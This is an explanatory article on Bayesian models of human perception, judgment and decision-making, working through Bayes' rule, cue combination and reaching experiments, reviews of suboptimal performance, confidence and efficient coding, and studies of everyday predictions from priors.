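# Bayesian models of human thought and decision-making: where they succeed and where experiments contradict them

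## What a Bayesian account of the mind claims

Bayesian models of the mind treat thinking as reasoning under uncertainty. A driver in fog has to work out how far ahead the next car is, a doctor whether a patient with a positive test is ill, and a child what a new word refers to. In each case the information fits more than one answer. A Bayesian model derives the best conclusion from how plausible each answer was beforehand and how well it fits what the person has observed. It then adds a rule for acting on that conclusion. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have built such models of vision, movement, memory, language learning and explicit judgments of probability, and for some seventy years they have compared the models with what people do.

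The probabilities in these models are subjective. Each is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone believes something, and it can differ from how often that thing happens. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on Bayesianism, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time. Mary thinks the coin is fair, so her subjective probability of heads is 0.5. She is wrong, but she may be reasoning perfectly well from what she knows. Because a Bayesian model can treat someone's reasoning as faultless even when their belief is false, the models are widely applicable but also hard to test.

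### Bayes' rule

Take a hypothesis H (the patient has the disease) and a piece of evidence E (the test came back positive). The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true; the upright bar means "given". The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

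P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The denominator, P(E), is the overall probability of seeing the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a disease affects 5 people in 1,000, so the prior for someone picked at random is 0.005. A test for it has a hit rate of 0.995, meaning that 99.5% of people with the disease test positive, and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, meaning that 1% of healthy people do. The probability of being ill and testing positive is 0.005 × 0.995, or 0.004975. The probability of being healthy and testing positive is 0.995 × 0.01, or 0.00995. The total probability of a positive result is therefore 0.014925, and the posterior probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.004975 / 0.014925, or about 0.33.

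Many people, including doctors, expect a much higher figure. The result is less surprising when expressed as numbers of people. Among 200,000 people, 1,000 have the disease, and 995 of those test positive. Of the 199,000 healthy people, 1,990 also test positive. Healthy people outnumber sick people two to one among the positives because there are so many more healthy people in the population.

The same rule has a second form that is often easier to work with. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, and in odds the rule becomes a single multiplication:

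posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its likelihood under the other. Here it is 0.995 / 0.01, or 99.5. The prior odds are 1 to 199. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 2, which is the same one-in-three probability as before.

For a patient whose symptoms had already put the probability of disease at one in three, the prior odds are 1 to 2. A positive result on the same test still has a likelihood ratio of 99.5, so the posterior odds are nearly 50 to 1, a probability of about 0.98. (A second positive test would raise the first patient's probability to the same level, provided that the errors of the two tests were unrelated.) The evidence from the single test is equally strong for both patients, yet the first is probably healthy and the other almost certainly ill.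 Tests of different strength can also lead to the same posterior. The encyclopedia's own example has a much less accurate test, wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and a more common disease, with a prior of 0.025. The posterior is again about 0.33.

### Measuring a departure from the rule

People's answers seldom land exactly on the posterior, so researchers need a way to express how far off they are and in what respect. The usual tool starts from the odds form. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and each of the two terms can then have a weight:

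log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Researchers calculate the left-hand side from the probability the person reports, and they fit a and b to many such reports. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has a = 1 and b = 1. The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman, in his textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain*, traces this version of the equation to a 1980 paper by the economist David Grether.

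If a is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, and at a = 0 the person ignores it. If a is above 1, the person gives the prior too much weight. If b is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is, which is called underinference. If b is above 1, the person treats the evidence as stronger than it is, which is called overinference.

| Weight on prior (a) | Weight on evidence (b) | Reported probability of disease |
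|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

A person who gives the prior half its proper weight answers 0.88, and a person who overreacts to the test answers 0.83. A single answer can't show which error someone made, so experimenters vary the prior and the evidence separately over many trials. They can also start people at even odds. The logarithm of even odds is zero, so the prior term is zero whatever the value of a, and any remaining error comes from b.

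This analysis requires the experimenter to know the correct prior and likelihood ratio, which is rare outside the laboratory. A standard solution is the urn task. The experimenter shows two urns with different mixtures of coloured marbles and states the chance of picking each urn (0.4 and 0.6 in Gershman's version). The experimenter then secretly picks an urn, draws a marble from it and asks which urn it came from, so every quantity in the equation is known. Gershman notes that the task is contrived, and some psychologists argue that people struggle with probabilities stated as numbers even when they handle uncertainty well in other forms. The weights also only summarise behaviour. A person with b = 0.5 might find the calculation hard, or might not believe what the experimenter said about the urns.

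### From belief to action

A posterior does not tell the doctor whether to treat. That depends on what is at stake, and here Bayesian models borrow from decision theory. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it to happen. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability given that action:

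EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

The decision rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be pleasure or money. According to the encyclopedia, someone may rank an outcome higher because it is fair or honourable, even if it makes them less happy.

Perception researchers usually express the same idea in terms of costs. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, break a decision into a likelihood function, a prior, a cost function and a decision rule. The cost function gives the penalty for each action in each state of the world, and the best decision rule picks the action with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10 for leaving a sick patient untreated, 1 for treating a healthy one, and 0 for a correct decision. If the posterior probability of disease is one in three, the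 expected penalty is 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3, for withholding treatment and 1 × 2/3, or about 0.67, for treating. The doctor should therefore treat, even though the patient is probably healthy. These penalties justify treatment whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1 in 11. If both mistakes had the same penalty, the threshold would be one half and the doctor should not treat this patient.

An odd-looking choice can therefore come from any of the four parts. A doctor who treats nearly everyone may overestimate how common the disease is, misjudge the accuracy of the test, dread missing a case, or do none of these and still choose badly. Experimenters commonly assume that participants have adopted the prior and costs set by the experiment, and then attribute any remaining error to the decision rule. Rahnev and Denison think this assumption is often wrong. In a task where people report whether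 they saw a faint signal, for instance, some participants may regard a false alarm as worse than a miss because reporting something they did not see feels like lying. Their choices may be reasonable given their own costs, even though they perform badly under the experimenter's.

### Three different claims

"People are Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and evidence for or against one of them may have no bearing on the others.

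The normative claim is that Bayes' rule and expected utility set the standard for good reasoning. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti gave a classic argument for it based on bets. Suppose Mary gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. She would then consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar whatever the weather. Anyone whose beliefs break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss like this, and philosophers have extended the argument to people who revise their beliefs in some way other than Bayes' rule. Not everyone agrees that being open to such bets is irrational. The economist Maurice Allais and later critics have also attacked expected utility as a standard for choice.

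The normative claim is about how people should reason, so experiments on how they actually reason cannot refute it, just as students' wrong answers cannot refute arithmetic. An argument that the rules require something unreasonable would count against it, as would a demonstration that reasoners with limited time and knowledge do better by another method.

The descriptive claim is that people's judgments and choices at least approximately match the Bayesian solution. It does not specify how people arrive at them. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a 1982 book, the vision scientist David Marr used a cash register to explain the difference between what a system computes and how it does so. The top level, which he called computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing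 costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. The next level covers the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and carrying the one. The lowest level is the hardware, which could be transistors or a child with a pencil. Marr held that the levels constrain one another only loosely, as he and Tomaso Poggio had found when studying how the brain matches the images from the two eyes. Experiments convinced them that the brain does not use their first algorithm, so they replaced it without changing their computational theory.

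The psychologist John Anderson extended this approach from vision to memory and reasoning, and called it "rational analysis". He has recalled that as late as 1987 he could not see how Marr's viewpoint would apply to them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists six steps in the method he settled on. The researcher specifies the goal of the mental system, models the environment to which it is adapted, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the best possible behaviour, compares that behaviour with the experimental record, and starts again if the two disagree. Anderson (1991) wrote in *Is human cognition adaptive?* that the predictions come from the statistical structure of the environment and not from an assumed structure of the mind.

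In a Bayesian account of memory, a fact should be easier to recall the more likely a person is to need it. Anderson and Lael Schooler looked for evidence in *New York Times* headlines, treating each appearance of a word as a demand on the reader to remember what it refers to. The pattern of those demands resembled the pattern the memory model assumed, and predictions based on it matched the main qualitative effects in memory experiments. Most rational analyses have no such check. Critics call them just-so stories, in which the theorist invents an environment to fit the data, and critics and defenders still dispute how far Bayesian models can be refuted.

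The descriptive claim is most open to refutation when researchers have measured the prior, the likelihood and the costs independently of the behaviour they want to explain. If weights fitted under those conditions remain far from 1, or if a non-Bayesian model predicts new data better, the claim is doubtful for that task. It may still hold for other tasks.

The most ambitious claim is the mechanistic one, that brains represent probabilities and carry out the Bayesian calculation or approximate it. This is at least feasible, since Gershman describes a model neuron that does the calculation by addition alone. The neuron starts at a voltage corresponding to the log prior odds of one hypothesis over another. Each incoming spike then shifts the voltage in proportion to the log ratio of the sending cell's firing rates under the two hypotheses. If the starting voltage is suitably adjusted, the running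 total is the log posterior odds.

A neuron could do this, but that is not evidence that any neuron does. Good performance is not strong evidence either, because a memorised table of responses could produce it. The mechanistic claim would be weakened if recordings showed that the brain keeps a best guess but no record of how uncertain that guess is. It would also be weakened if people who had learned a prior in one setting and a level of noise in another could not combine them when both changed. Poor performance would be only weak evidence against the claim, because a brain could apply Bayes' rule exactly to a mistaken prior and get the wrong answer every time.

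### History

Psychologists first tried Bayes' rule as a description of human thought in the 1950s and 1960s, when Ward Edwards and others began testing statistical decision theory in the laboratory. They found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and called this conservatism. This fairly favourable view of the Bayesian account lasted until the early 1970s, when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people could be led to ignore base rates (how common something is in the relevant population). They proposed that people judge probability by heuristics, simple rules that leave out part of the information, and wrote in 1972 that the results were "discouraging" for anyone hoping to see humans as good intuitive statisticians. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on Bayesian models of cognition, the recovery began in the late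 1980s with Roger Shepard, who used Bayes' rule to explain how people and animals generalise from one object to another, not how people make explicit probability judgments. Anderson's book on rational analysis followed in 1990. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater reinterpreted a well-known error in logical reasoning as a sensible search for information, and after 2000 new statistical methods from machine learning made much larger models practical.

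The revival did not overturn Kahneman and Tversky's findings. It rested partly on the idea that a person can violate Bayes' rule when asked for a probability while their visual system follows it.

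## Combining noisy signals in perception and movement

Bayesian models have passed their strictest tests in perception. The senses are noisy, so someone who feels the same block ten times with closed eyes will judge its height a little differently each time. Usually the person can also look at the block. Sight and touch are then two cues, or sources of information about the same thing. An observer who combines several imperfect cues well can make better estimates than one who relies on the best cue alone.

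### Weighting cues by their reliability

Suppose sight gives an estimate x₁ of the block's height and touch gives an estimate x₂. Each is right on average but scatters around the true height, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. (The standard deviation is the typical size of an error, and its square is the variance.) The two errors are unrelated, and each follows the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. The obvious way to combine the estimates is a weighted average:

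estimate = w × x₁ + (1 − w) × x₂

The weights add up to 1, so the result is right on average whatever w is. The choice of w does affect the scatter:

variance = w² × σ₁² + (1 − w)² × σ₂²

The variance is lowest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when w × σ₁² = (1 − w) × σ₂². Solving for w gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each cue's weight is therefore proportional to its reliability, defined as 1 divided by its variance. With these weights, the combined variance is σ₁² × σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²), which is always smaller than the variance of either cue alone.

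If the standard deviation is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, the reliabilities are 1 and 1/4, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the estimate from sight is 55 mm and the estimate from touch is 57 mm, the best combined estimate is 55.4 mm. Its variance is 0.8, compared with 1 for sight and 4 for touch alone, so even a much less reliable cue improves the estimate slightly.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. For each reading, the likelihood plotted against height is a Gaussian curve. Multiplying the two curves gives a narrower Gaussian that peaks at the weighted average. This is the posterior if all heights were equally probable beforehand. If the prior is instead Gaussian, it enters the formula exactly as another cue would, so a more definite expectation gets more weight.

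### Sight, touch and reaching

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested the formula in 2002, in what Rahnev and Denison call a classic example of cue combination. Four people judged the height of a virtual ridge, about 55 mm high, by looking at it, feeling it between finger and thumb, or doing both. Two force-feedback devices pushed back on the fingertips to simulate the ridge. A mirror hid the hand and showed a three-dimensional image of the ridge made of dots. Ernst and Banks made sight less reliable by scattering the dots in depth.

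Ernst and Banks first tested sight and touch separately. They presented two ridges for a second each, asked which was taller, and found the smallest difference that people could reliably detect. This threshold was about 8.5% of the ridge's height for touch. For sight, it rose from 4% with a clean image to 20% with the noisiest one. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so these figures determine in advance how much weight sight should have when people use both senses: about 0.82 with the clean image and 0.15 with the noisiest.

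In the main experiment, people saw and felt the ridge together, and on some trials the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm. Nobody noticed the conflict. Ernst and Banks calculated how much each sense had contributed by finding which ridge with matching seen and felt heights seemed as tall as the conflicting one. The weights shifted from sight to touch as the image became noisier, and both the weights and the thresholds for sight and touch together stayed close to the predictions. The thresholds matter because a person who relied on sight in some trials and touch in others could produce the right average weights but would not gain any precision. The noise varied unpredictably from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the second that the ridge was present.

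In earlier experiments, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle. They perceived a rectangle, and psychologists concluded that vision dominates touch. The Bayesian formula also explains this result, but it implies that vision dominates only when it is much more reliable than touch. Ernst and Banks could make touch dominate by degrading the image.

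Researchers have since found near-optimal combination for many other pairs of cues, including sight with hearing and sight with the sense of balance. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, tested whether it also occurs within touch. Someone who holds a disk by its edge between finger and thumb can judge its size from the distance between the fingers and from how the curved edge dents the skin. Allen and Goldreich compared optimal weighting with two simpler rules (using only the better cue, or taking a plain average) and concluded that people weight the cues optimally.

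In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert ran a similar test on movement, using a prior that people had to learn. People reached for a target without seeing their hand. A cursor stood in for the fingertip, but it was shifted sideways by an amount that changed on every trial, averaging 1 cm with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The cursor appeared only briefly, halfway through the reach, as a sharp dot or a blurred cloud, and on some trials it did not appear at all. To hit the target, people had to estimate the shift on that trial and correct for it. If the cursor seemed to be 2 cm off and the blur also had a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the view and the prior would have equal weights, and the best estimate of the shift would be 1.5 cm.

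As the blur increased, people's corrections moved away from what they had just seen and towards the average shift, as the model predicts. But Rahnev and Denison count this experiment among the departures from optimality, because people underestimated how uncertain the blurred view was.

### Where perception falls short

Rahnev and Denison collected hundreds of results that conflict with the optimal model. They first wrote down the assumptions that most such studies make, often without stating them. These studies assume that the noise is Gaussian, enters when the senses register the stimulus, and does not depend on earlier trials. They also assume that the observer shares the experimenter's prior and costs, calculates correctly and uses the best decision rule. Rahnev and Denison called any behaviour that conflicts with these combined assumptions suboptimal, so a result on their list does not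 show which assumption is wrong.

The results fall into eight classes. Several involve a criterion, the level of sensory evidence at which an observer switches from one answer to the other.

| Task | Typical departure |
|---|---|
| Choosing between two stimuli | Individuals favour one of the answers |
| Keeping a steady criterion | Answers drift towards the previous one, or change with the size of the reward |
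| Adjusting to unequal probabilities or payoffs | People move the criterion too little |
| Trading speed against accuracy | People usually take too long |
| Rating confidence | Too high on hard tasks, too low on easy ones |
| Doing two related tasks | Performance on one does not predict the other as it should |
| Combining cues | Wrong weights, or no benefit from the second cue |
| Illusions, after-effects and shifts of attention | Things look different from how they are |

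Averaging over people can hide the first of these departures, because biases in opposite directions cancel out. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, in four sessions of 480 trials each. The two tilts were equally common, and in experiments of this kind the group's average criterion is usually close to the best one. Yet in 57 of the 68 sessions, the person gave one answer significantly more often than the other. Chance would produce three or four such sessions. The biases were also fairly stable from one session to the next, though some may have been small, because a split of about 55 to 45 is significant over 480 trials.

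People also move their criterion too little when one stimulus becomes more common or earns a larger reward. The best shift can be the same in both cases, but most studies find that people fall further short of it when the reward changes. One explanation is that people care about being right as well as about being paid. That could also explain why they take too long over each decision when they would earn more by answering faster. Rahnev and Denison warn that researchers have hardly tested this preference for accuracy independently.

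Even cue combination, the strongest case for the model, has exceptions. In one study, people locating an object by sight and sound treated sight as more reliable than it was. In others, some observers were no more precise with two cues than with one. In *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, Kirsch and Kunde (2019) had people adjust cursors by hand to enclose an object on a screen. Biases and precision changed in the directions that optimal weighting predicts, but not by the predicted amounts.

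Children do not combine cues optimally until about the age of ten. This can be an advantage when two visual cues to the slant of a surface disagree, because children can still use each cue separately, while adults blend them and lose access to the individual cues.

Some failures to blend cues are consistent with the model. If sight and hearing disagree widely, the signals probably come from different objects, and a Bayesian observer who allows for that possibility will ignore one of them. However, most of the misweighting that Rahnev and Denison report occurred when the cues nearly agreed. They also note that the successful experiments typically used trained observers, who did many trials with cues that gave similar answers. People may weight an unfamiliar cue badly because they have had no chance to learn how reliable it is.

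### Finding the source of the errors

In most experiments, it is impossible to tell whether an error comes from a mistaken prior, imprecise senses, poor calculation or a careless choice of answer. Several teams have designed tasks that separate these causes.

Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, showed people the prior on a screen so that they didn't have to learn it. People saw a line of 100 dots and imagined them as children in a courtyard. One child, picked at random, had thrown a ball straight ahead but with poor aim, and people had to use the ball's landing position to work out who threw it. The density of the dots represented the prior, which changed on every trial and could be Gaussian, lopsided or two-peaked. In earlier experiments, people had needed thousands of trials to show any sign of using a two-peaked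 prior.

When people could see the prior, they did about as well with two peaks as with one. The earlier difficulty was therefore probably in learning the complicated prior rather than computing with it. Their answers were still worse than optimal and varied a good deal. Acerbi and colleagues compared many models of this variation. They rejected probability matching, in which people choose each position as often as it is likely to be right, and the idea that people average a few random draws from the posterior. In the best-fitting model, people approximately followed Bayes' rule but misjudged the prior's width and position, slightly misjudged the ball's accuracy, occasionally lapsed, and worked from a noisy version of the posterior.

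That last ingredient is an example of computational noise, the term the review *Noise in Cognition* uses for random error in the mental operations between sensing and responding. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, measured how much this noise contributes to suboptimal choices. Their participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, described as cards, and decided which of two or three decks the cards came from. The decks overlapped so much that one card was weak evidence, so participants had to add up evidence over the whole sequence.

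Each possible source of error would produce a different pattern. A careless choice of answer happens once per trial, so it would add as much variability after two cards as after 16, but the variability grew steadily with the number of cards. Poor eyesight would add error with every card, but it could explain the results only if people could not tell apart tilts that differed by less than 19 degrees with two decks, or 23 degrees with three, even though the patterns were of the same kind. When Drugowitsch and colleagues measured this limit directly, by asking on some trials only about the last card, it was 2.4 degrees. In a model that included all three sources of error, interpreting and adding up the evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in one experiment and 96% in another.

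Errors in that process could come from a wrong method applied consistently or from a good method applied unreliably. A third experiment distinguished the two by secretly showing every sequence twice. Someone with a fixed bias makes the same mistake both times, whereas random error often leads to different answers. Fixed biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, accounted for about a third of the shortfall, and random error for nearly all the rest. With two decks, people lost about 29% of the information in each card to random error. This method also counts a change of strategy during the experiment as random error, so it may overstate how much of the error is random. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with theories that explain every mistake by a heuristic, because a fixed heuristic gives the same answer to the same sequence.

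If people knew about this kind of noise, they could compensate by relying more on the prior when their own impression is less trustworthy. Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) tested whether people do this in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*. Participants judged the average tilt of eight striped patterns. The experimenters made the task harder either by making the stripes faint, so that they were hard to see, or by making the eight tilts differ from one another, so that they were easy to see but hard to average. Accuracy fell by about 12% in either case.

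On half of the trials, a cue showed which answer had a 75% chance of being right. When the stripes were faint, people relied on this cue more than usual, as they should. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than usual. They were also overconfident. When they could skip a trial for a 75% chance of being marked correct, they attempted more varied trials than faint ones, although they were equally accurate on both. A Bayesian model in which people allow for noise in seeing but not in averaging reproduced these results. Noise makes extreme averages more common, and someone who does not allow for it mistakes them for strong evidence.

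Herce Castañón and colleagues suggest that this blindness explains why people look nearly optimal in perceptual tasks and biased in tasks that involve more thought. Most of the noise in perceptual tasks is in the senses, whose limits people know, while much of the noise in the other tasks comes from combining facts that are each clear. The experiments support this explanation for averaging tilts, but the researchers did not test whether it extends to written problems about people and their occupations.

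These results raise the possibility that people have the right strategy and carry it out badly. Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, tested it by comparing several strategies, each with and without errors in its execution. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and reported whether one of them was a target. Targets tilted clockwise and the others anticlockwise. If a typical ellipse tilts by μ degrees one way or the other and an observer sees a tilt of x (positive for clockwise), the likelihood ratio for "target" over "not a target" at that place is

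exp( 2 × x × μ / total variance )

where the total variance includes both the observer's own noise and any variation in the tilts themselves. Since the target is present on half the trials and could be in any of the four places, the best rule is to average the four ratios and answer "present" if the result is above 1.

With μ = 5 and a total variance of 25, three ellipses that seem to tilt 5 degrees anticlockwise each have a ratio of about 0.14. If the fourth seems to tilt 5 degrees clockwise, its ratio is about 7.4, the average is about 1.9, and the observer should answer "present". If the fourth seems to tilt only 2 degrees clockwise, the average drops to about 0.7 and the answer should be "absent". A heuristic observer might instead apply a cut-off to the most clockwise tilt, or go by the average tilt.

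People's ability to distinguish target from non-target displays fell 18.1% short of the optimum. Stengård and van den Berg compared 14 models, and the one that fitted best used the Bayesian rule with errors in the calculation. It fitted better than the Bayesian model without such errors and all ten heuristic models. In earlier studies, poor decisions could often be mistaken for the effects of sensory noise, so Stengård and van den Berg used a separate task to limit how much sensory noise the error-free model could assume. But the best-fitting model doesn't identify the source of the errors, which could be noisy neurons, a mistaken idea of the task or wrong weights on the four ellipses.

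### Confidence

Choosing the more likely of two answers uses only part of the posterior. An observer with the whole posterior should also know how likely that answer is to be right. Many researchers assume that a feeling of confidence is this probability. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, called this the Bayesian confidence hypothesis and tested it against alternatives.

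Eleven trained people assigned tilted shapes to one of two categories and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In one task, the categories had different average tilts. In the second, both categories were centred on the horizontal, but one had a narrow range of tilts and the other a wide range. In that task, the best answer depends on how clearly the observer sees the shape. A shape that appears slightly tilted probably belongs to the narrow category if the view is poor, because its true tilt may be close to zero, but it may well belong to the wide category if the view is sharp.

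People took the quality of their view into account, and a model that ignored it fitted badly. But two heuristic models fitted better than the Bayesian one. They set the boundaries between responses with a linear or quadratic function of visual uncertainty, without computing a posterior. Their advantage in statistical score was over 1,000 points summed across the participants, and Adler and Ma regard a difference of 5 as very strong evidence. Allowing the Bayesian observer to hold mistaken beliefs about the categories narrowed the gap to the quadratic model but did not close it. The two heuristic models closely imitate the Bayesian one, though, because Adler and Ma designed their formulas to resemble the Bayesian boundaries.

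Hsin-Hung Li and Ma found a more specific discrepancy in 2020 by offering three possible answers instead of two. If confidence is the probability of being right, only the probability of the chosen answer should matter. Someone whose three probabilities are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 should be as confident as someone whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The model that best fit people's confidence ratings instead used the gap between the probabilities of the two leading answers, which makes the first person much less confident. With only two answers, this gap and the probability of the chosen answer rise and fall together, so earlier experiments could not distinguish these models.

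Other studies have also found that confidence reflects the evidence imperfectly. When people judge their own decisions, they give extra weight to evidence for the answer they chose, even in tasks where they weighed both sides equally when choosing. In one study that Rahnev and Denison review, people's confidence ratings reflected only 77% of the information needed to explain their choices, though other studies have found no loss.

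### Percepts that move away from the prior

In the standard model a prior pulls perception towards what is common. This accounts for some illusions. A faint moving pattern looks slower than a clear one, and a popular explanation is that most things are still or slow, so the prior for slow speeds has more influence when the view is poor. (The explanation has limits: at high speeds a faint pattern can look faster than it is.)

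Other illusions shift perception away from what experience would predict, and psychologists sometimes call them anti-Bayesian. A line a few degrees from vertical looks more tilted than it is, although it should look closer to vertical because vertical and horizontal edges are the most common in everyday scenes. When people lift a small and a large object of the same weight, the small one feels heavier, although small things are usually lighter.

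Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker proposed an explanation for the tilted lines in 2015. Stocker recalls in *Credo for optimality* that they suspected the standard model was wrong about the noise. They added the hypothesis of efficient coding, which holds that the brain has limited resources for representing the world and devotes more of them to what is common. Tilts near vertical are common, so the brain would register them more finely than others.

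One can picture this as a ruler with marks at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 degrees from vertical. The marks are closer together where lines are more common, so that every interval contains the same share of the lines a person sees. The spacing therefore already incorporates the prior. If a reading of 3 is correct half the time and otherwise one mark out, equally often in each direction, the true tilt is 1, 3 or 6 degrees, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The best estimate is the average, 3.25 degrees, which is farther from vertical than the reading even though the observer has used the prior correctly. This happens because an error of one mark covers more degrees on the side away from vertical, which outweighs the prior's pull toward vertical.

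Wei and Stocker also used the theory to predict that noise in the brain would push estimates away from the common value, while noise in the stimulus would draw them back towards it. They found both effects in published data. In 2017 they derived a general rule that the bias at any point is proportional to the slope of the squared discrimination threshold there. An explanation based on how finely the brain codes tilt does not automatically extend to the size–weight illusion.

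### The defence of optimality

Stocker, in one of 27 commentaries published alongside Rahnev and Denison's review, agrees with them that "optimal or suboptimal" is a poorly defined choice. But he thinks it would be a mistake to give up optimality as a working assumption, because it lets researchers derive a precise model of a new task before they collect any data, and he sees no alternative that does this equally well. When the model fails, he thinks they should ask what limitation is missing from it, as he and Wei did. On this view, an observer is optimal if it does as well as possible within the brain's limits. Researchers have only begun to find those limits, so he thinks it is too early to say whether perception is optimal.

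Some commentators disputed the evidence. Patrick Simen and Fuat Balcı pointed out that two of the articles listed as showing a poor trade-off between speed and accuracy mainly reported good ones, and Rahnev and Denison accepted the correction. Other commentators surveyed 23 years of articles and found about as many claims of suboptimality as of optimality, which undercuts the complaint that the field is preoccupied with optimality. Rahnev and Denison replied that the claims of optimality had appeared in more prominent journals. Journals with an impact factor above 10 had published four such claims and none of suboptimality, though these numbers are very small.

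The two sides disagree less on the main question than their titles suggest. Rahnev and Denison accept that assuming optimality can be a good way to generate hypotheses. They object to concluding from this that people are optimal, because researchers can always make behaviour look optimal by assuming enough limitations. They ask researchers to test each added limitation separately, on new tasks and new people. Efficient coding has begun to meet this standard, because it makes predictions about noise and sensitivity as well as the biases it was introduced to explain. Researchers have not yet tested the supposed preference for accuracy over reward as thoroughly.

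## Prior knowledge and base rates

In the perceptual experiments, people either learned a prior over many trials or saw it on a screen. Most everyday judgments depend on priors built up over years, such as a sense of how long people live or how much films earn. People's predictions about these familiar quantities can match the Bayesian answer closely, but many people ignore the prior when an experimenter states it as a number in a written problem.

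### Predicting everyday quantities

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, asked 350 undergraduates to predict a total from a single observation. In one question, students predicted a film's total takings from the $10 million it had taken so far, without being told how long it had been running. In others, they predicted a man's lifespan from his current age, or a cake's full baking time from how long it had been in the oven. Each student answered one question on each of five topics, and the instructions discouraged calculation.

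The best answer depends on the shape of the prior. Suppose a film has taken t so far and will take T in the end. If a person is equally likely to hear about the film at any point in its earnings, every figure between 0 and T is equally probable, so the likelihood of t is 1/T. Film totals roughly follow a power law, in which the prior probability of T is proportional to 1/T^g for some constant g. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T^(g+1) for totals above t, and from this

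P(T > x | t) = (t / x)^g

Griffiths and Tenenbaum defined the best prediction as the median of the posterior, the value that the true total is equally likely to fall above or below. Setting the probability that the total exceeds x to one half gives x = 2^(1/g) × t. For the 5,302 films in their data, the multiplier is about 1.5, so g is about 1.7. A film that has made $40 million should finish at about $60 million, and one that has made $6 million at about $9 million. The predicted further earnings grow with the current figure because a high figure is evidence that the film is one of the rare big earners.

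Applied to life spans, the same rule would absurdly predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and that her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Life spans follow a roughly Gaussian curve with an average of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. The best prediction for a man of 18, 39 or 51 is therefore about 75. For a man who is already 75, it is a few years more, and for a man of 96, it is only slightly more than 96.

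| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best prediction of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Life spans, running times of films | Near the average at first, later slightly above the current value |
| Power law | Film takings, lengths of poems | A fixed multiple of the current value |
| Erlang (a hump with a long tail) | Terms in the US House of Representatives, reigns of pharaohs | The current value plus a fixed amount |

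Griffiths and Tenenbaum took the priors from public records, so they could not adjust the priors to fit the students' answers. The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the Bayesian ones for life spans, running times, film takings, poems and terms in the House. They were also close for cake baking times, even though these follow an irregular distribution that fits none of the three shapes. No single rule, such as doubling the observed value, could produce all of these results.

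The students' predictions of pharaohs' reigns had the right pattern but were too high. According to the records, they should have added about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh had already ruled. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies adding about 12. With that mistaken prior, the model fitted the predictions well. The students seem to have reasoned correctly from a wrong idea of how long pharaohs reigned, perhaps one based on modern monarchs. Researchers disagree about how waiting times on hold are distributed, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum inferred that prior from the students' answers, which makes the question about waiting on hold much weaker evidence.

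Griffiths et al. (2012) later cited this experiment as a rare case of using a Bayesian model to argue that people behave optimally. But the model matched the median answer of a large group, which can be accurate even when individual answers are not. Suppose each student, asked about an 18-year-old man, thinks of one man who has died and answers with his age at death. Individual answers would typically be 16 years off, but the median of 200 answers would be close to 75.

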